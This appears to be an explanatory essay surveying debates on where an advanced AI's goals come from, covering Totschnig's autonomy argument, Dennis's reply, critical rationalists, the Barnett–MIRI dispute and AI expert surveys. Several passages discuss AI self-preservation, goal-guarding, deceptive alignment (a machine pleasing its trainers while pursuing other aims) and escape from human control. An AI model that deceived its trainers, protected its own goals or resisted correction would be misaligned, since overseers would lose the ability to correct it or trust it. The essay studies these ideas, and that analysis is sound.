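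Some philosophers summarize the danger without mentioning instructions. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about a paper in the journal *Ratio*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It follows that a superintelligent machine might have a goal, "instrumental or final", that conflicts with human existence. The argument doesn't require a person to have supplied that goal.

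Wheeler's handbook chapter *Autonomy* describes the most vivid fear about AI as a superintelligence with "self-generated goals and interests". Wheeler is describing a general unease, which people could have picked up from films as easily as from Bostrom. Still, the reading centred on the goals people specify was not the only one available to educated readers.

### A machine that sets its own goals

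The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes the most detailed complaint in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, as a self-driving car does. Philosophers often mean something stronger, that an agent decides for itself what to pursue, which Kant called giving oneself the law. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in this stronger sense, and that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others are wrong to deny it.

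He calls Bostrom's argument that a machine has a reason to keep its goals the *finality argument*. If a machine maximizes $U$ and considers switching to some other goal $U'$, it will normally find that

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } U']$$

The machine uses $U$ on both sides because it compares the options before its goal changes. If its goal is to make paperclips, it might expect to make 1,000 by keeping that goal and 10 by turning itself into a stamp collector. The stamps it would own have no value under $U$, so it keeps its goal.

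Totschnig first considers two objections to the finality argument that he finds inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change what they live for, as when someone gives up a political cause for her family. Defenders reply that evolution left people with a jumble of drives, so they never had a single final goal to change. The second is that never reconsidering a goal seems unintelligent, but defenders reply that this may be a human prejudice.

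Totschnig's own objection to the finality argument is that a machine's goal isn't separate from its beliefs, because the goal depends on them for its meaning. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine asks whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip once it has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the machine decides that it isn't, it has a reason to stop before it gets that far. Petersen thought that programmers might avoid the question by specifying an exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of a metre refers to how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second. If the theories turn out to be wrong, the machine has to reinterpret the goal, much as we would if someone told us to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things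 gave off.

Totschnig grants that the goal might keep the same name, but says people couldn't predict how the machine would pursue it. He admits that this depends on speculation about how far a machine's understanding would shift. Some shifts make no practical difference. For example, scientists redefined the metre in 1983 without changing everyday measurements.

Totschnig considers another argument incontrovertible. A machine with general intelligence would understand that a goal matters only if some value supports it, so it would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by values it recognized. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever view is right. He concludes that people needn't fear a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but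 can't hope to keep a superintelligent machine under their control.

This argument has a gap where the machine loses respect for its goal. Suppose our cleaning robot works out that nothing in the universe makes clean floors valuable. It could stop cleaning or carry on. It would stop only if it already wanted its goals to be justified. Many people do want that, but Totschnig doesn't show that every intelligent machine would. Bostrom's machine, which knows what its makers meant but doesn't care, could likewise keep its goal after learning that nothing justifies it.

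The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replied to Totschnig in the same journal. She agrees that machines may well change their utility functions, but gives a more ordinary reason. The finality argument assumes that a machine can predict perfectly what its actions will do to its goal, and no machine can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine modifies itself 1,000 times, and that each modification has a 0.1% chance of altering its goal in a way it didn't foresee. The probability that the goal survives them all is

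$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so the machine probably ends up with a different goal, even though it never chose to change it.

Dennis also doubts that a machine needs to change its final goal to count as autonomous. A machine whose highest goal was to serve humanity might make paperclips for a while, decide that people had enough, and move on to something else. Most people would call it autonomous although its highest goal never changed. She thinks that if people could give a machine fixed values of this kind, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly. This is the best answer to Totschnig's pessimism about control, though she says nobody yet knows how to express such values in a form a machine can use.

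Totschnig says his opponents imagine future AI as too much like today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher who discussed Totschnig's paper on an ethics blog, was sceptical of the whole debate. He thought its participants were expected to project an image of human intelligence onto future AI and then argue about whether it was the right one.

Totschnig, for example, took the specification-centred view from these works. He says that human creators gave Bostrom's paperclip machine its goal. But he also cites Tegmark's remark that intelligent beings may outgrow their goals, and he quotes Bostrom on ontological crises, in which a machine's old goal loses its clear meaning. His complaint is that most writers reached the wrong conclusion, not that the field ignores the alternative.

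Totschnig also leaves out learned goals. He writes that the creators of present systems define their utility functions, which then stay the same while the systems operate. A year earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had published their theory of how training can produce a goal different from the one the creators defined. Totschnig's machine begins with the goal people gave it and later outgrows that goal. His criticism of Bostrom therefore keeps Bostrom's assumption that the machine starts with a given goal, which is the part of Bostrom's picture that is least accurate for trained networks.

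### Goals as ideas that a mind can criticize

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, have made a similar complaint. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, posted by EpistemicHope, summarizes their view before answering it. They distinguish programs that follow a fixed method from minds that can invent and criticize explanations. They think any real artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to think about anything a person can, would have to be such a mind. Its goals would be ideas like any others, so it could criticize and improve them.

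On this view, the machine's starting goals would matter about as much as a person's inborn fear of heights. People with that fear can learn to enjoy skydiving. Trying to lock in a machine's values would either cripple its creativity or enslave it, so people should raise it as they would a child, with love and moral arguments.

EpistemicHope takes AI risk seriously, but he agrees with some of this and doesn't assume that an AGI's goals would stay fixed. He thinks its goals would be ideas in its memory, and that they would change more easily than a person's because the machine could rewrite its own code. He also thinks it would be terrible to lock in anyone's present values.

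EpistemicHope disagrees about what directs the change, arguing that an agent can judge a goal only by other goals it already has. A student who wonders whether to become a doctor might ask how happy it would make him, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants to please his father. Each of these questions appeals to something he cares about. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, the reason would be true, but it wouldn't persuade him unless he wanted more orange things.

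The student can then question the goals he used, such as making money, but only by appealing to other goals, such as security or giving to charity. Eventually he reaches goals that he holds for no further reason, or goals that support each other. EpistemicHope concludes that an agent's present goals always descend from the ones it started with, even if it has since abandoned some of them. A machine that started without concern for people could criticize its goals for a very long time and never acquire that concern.

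This is a strong reply to the idea that criticism alone would make a machine good, but it applies only to changes that an agent makes for reasons. People also come to like things through habit or exposure, and training can change a network without giving it any argument. The skydiver may have lost her fear just by jumping often, without ever judging it by some other goal.

Dennis questions the broader assumption that an AGI will optimize for a fixed goal, since AI researchers have several other designs. In some planning programs, a goal is a state of the world that the program either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips, and the program may have no final goal. Other programs take a good action that they can find quickly, or choose a safe action over a risky one with a higher expected score.

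The best reply is that a machine could start without a fixed goal and still end up with one, because, according to the finality argument, it has a reason to protect whatever it cares about now. Bostrom told Martin Ford something similar. The reply is weaker for a machine with many conflicting drives, because it has no single goal to protect, and protecting one drive may mean suppressing another. A fixed goal is therefore one plausible outcome, and assuming one is convenient in a short talk, but nobody has shown that every advanced machine would have one.

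In a forum post, Freestone says he thinks Bostrom has the order of goals backwards. He understands Bostrom to mean that an AI's final goal is whatever people program it to do, and that self-preservation follows from that goal. Freestone puts self-preservation first. His example is a species of bacteria that lives in the light organ of a small squid. The bacteria each release a little of a signalling protein, and they glow only when there is enough of it to show that they are crowded together inside the squid. They glow because this helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, Freestone argues, an AI that doesn't look after itself will disappear before it can do much else.

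But a dishwasher lasts for years without maintaining itself because its owners find it useful. An AI could also survive because people run, copy and repair it. Freestone's argument requires competition in which AIs that protect themselves outlast those that don't, and he does worry about conditions in which an AI could evolve. His criticism is another example of how a reader could take Bostrom to mean only programmed goals, but it is based more on biology than on how engineers train AI.

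### What did the older texts say was hard?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, read the older texts most closely. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked what Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger had originally said was difficult about alignment.

Barnett's argument depends on separating three possibilities. A cleaning robot might know that its owner wants to keep the children's drawings without revealing this. It might reliably tell her, whenever she asks, which papers are worth keeping. Or it might want to keep the drawings itself. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected machines to have trouble understanding people. But he thought MIRI had considered it hard both to get a usable statement of what people value and to make a machine care about it. GPT-4 could already answer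 ordinary moral questions sensibly, and it usually did what its users meant. He concluded that MIRI should become more optimistic, because specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI had expected.

Readers had good evidence for thinking that these works were about given goals. In a 2016 talk on why alignment might be hard, Yudkowsky told a story about programmers who specify a utility function badly. In 2017, Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse has told it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. Bensinger had written that the genie knows what you want but doesn't care. As Barnett points out, that genie does care about the utility function its makers wrote and is indifferent only to what they meant by it, so Bensinger's example also involves a given goal.

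But Soares also said in his talk that the part of the machine that chooses actions must be correctly connected to the objective. Listeners would probably remember the broom better than this point, which is about whether the machine will pursue what people specify.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into a machine's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He said the complexity of human values mattered because complicated things are harder to get into a machine's preferences than simple ones. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting, and that he had said several times that MIRI expected machines to understand people.

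A commenter suggested that the disagreement was about the length of the instructions. If GPT-4 knows roughly what is good, a programmer can replace a vast description of human values with a line of code that asks GPT-4. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his position. Another participant objected that a line of code could also call a random telephone number and ask whoever answered, and that this would hardly solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and check every decision. This reply addresses specification well, but it doesn't explain why the machine would follow the advice.

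One defender of MIRI's view argued that it is harder to give a machine the right preferences than true beliefs, because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. A machine with false beliefs about astronomy makes bad predictions, but a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi can be an excellent astronomer. A critic replied that trainers can correct preferences too, by rewarding good behaviour. The defender answered that if the machine believes that pleasing its trainers will help it calculate more digits, it will earn the same reward as a machine that shares their values. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem deceptive alignment, and it does not result from badly worded goals.

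Another reader, Tor Økland Barstad, said that MIRI had seemed to give too much attention to outer alignment compared with inner alignment, although it had discussed both for as long as he could remember. Bensinger replied that "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment" in MIRI's introduction to corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction, although he said that inner alignment hadn't been necessary to illustrate the problem there. His concession applies only to that introduction, but it is still valuable evidence because he was otherwise arguing that readers had misunderstood MIRI.

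Soares has said that he usually begins with the fragility of human values because most audiences need to understand that first, though he considers inner alignment the larger problem. People who stopped after his introduction would have learned about the problem he considers smaller.

A year later, Barnett wrote that he had expressed himself carelessly, and he restated his main point. In his view, many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected programmers to give an AI a specific goal, perhaps by writing a utility function in Python or C++, and thought the AI would pursue it to a disastrous extreme. Bostrom mentioned the same two languages in his 2015 TED talk, but only to dismiss the idea. Another reader who reviewed the dispute disliked the claim that Yudkowsky's old essays had only made a narrow technical point, because it would mean that many capable readers had misunderstood them from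 the start.

The dispute shows that someone could read these texts closely, quote them at length and still find mainly a problem of specification in them. Such a reader need not think MIRI ignored everything else, since Barnett himself thought MIRI had considered both problems hard.

### What surveys have measured

The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research project AI Impacts, asked machine-learning researchers to rate an argument by Russell. The question quoted him as saying that the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argued that a machine's utility function may not match human values, and that the machine will try to survive and gather resources "to succeed in its assigned task".

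Russell adds a mathematical point. If a machine optimizes a function of $n$ variables, but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a household has 10 units of electricity a day, and a machine divides them between cleaning, $x_1$, and heating, $x_2$, so that

$$x_1 + x_2 = 10$$

If the objective counts only cleaning, the machine sets $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the house is clean but the family freezes. Here $n$ is 2 and $k$ is 1. Russell compares such results with the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

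AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that two thirds of researchers considered this problem at least moderately important, and about a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. In 2022, those shares were 82% and 60%. That year, 21% called it one of the most important problems in the field, 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI, and 4% said it wasn't a real problem. Each person in the 2022 survey answered only some of the questions, and the response rate was 17%, so researchers who already cared about the subject may have been overrepresented.

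The ratings show that many researchers took the Midas problem seriously, but not what they thought about self-arising goals. A researcher who believes that every dangerous goal comes from a bad instruction could choose "a very important problem", and so could one who worries mostly about goals that arise in training but also considers instructions important. The question doesn't mention final goals that the machine develops on its own, and it treats survival only as a means to an assigned task. AI Impacts also didn't ask whether respondents had read Russell's book or what they thought other researchers were working on.

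In 2016, AI Impacts also asked researchers what people most often misunderstand about AI. Of the 74 who described a misunderstanding, five, or 7%, mentioned the belief that AI will go outside its programming. This is closer to the subject, but it shows only what five researchers thought the public believed. "Outside its programming" is also ambiguous. An agent that learns to run right instead of looking for a coin hasn't gone outside its programming, since it does what its trained network computes. A researcher could reject the popular idea that machines will break free of their code and still expect them to have goals that nobody chose.

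No study appears to have measured whether reading these books or watching these talks leads people to conclude that the field ignores self-arising goals. Researchers could test this by giving one group the Midas story, another an account of the CoinRun agent, and a third neither, then asking everyone where a dangerous machine's goals might come from and which of these possibilities AI researchers study. The third group is needed because many people will have formed an opinion from films before they open a book.
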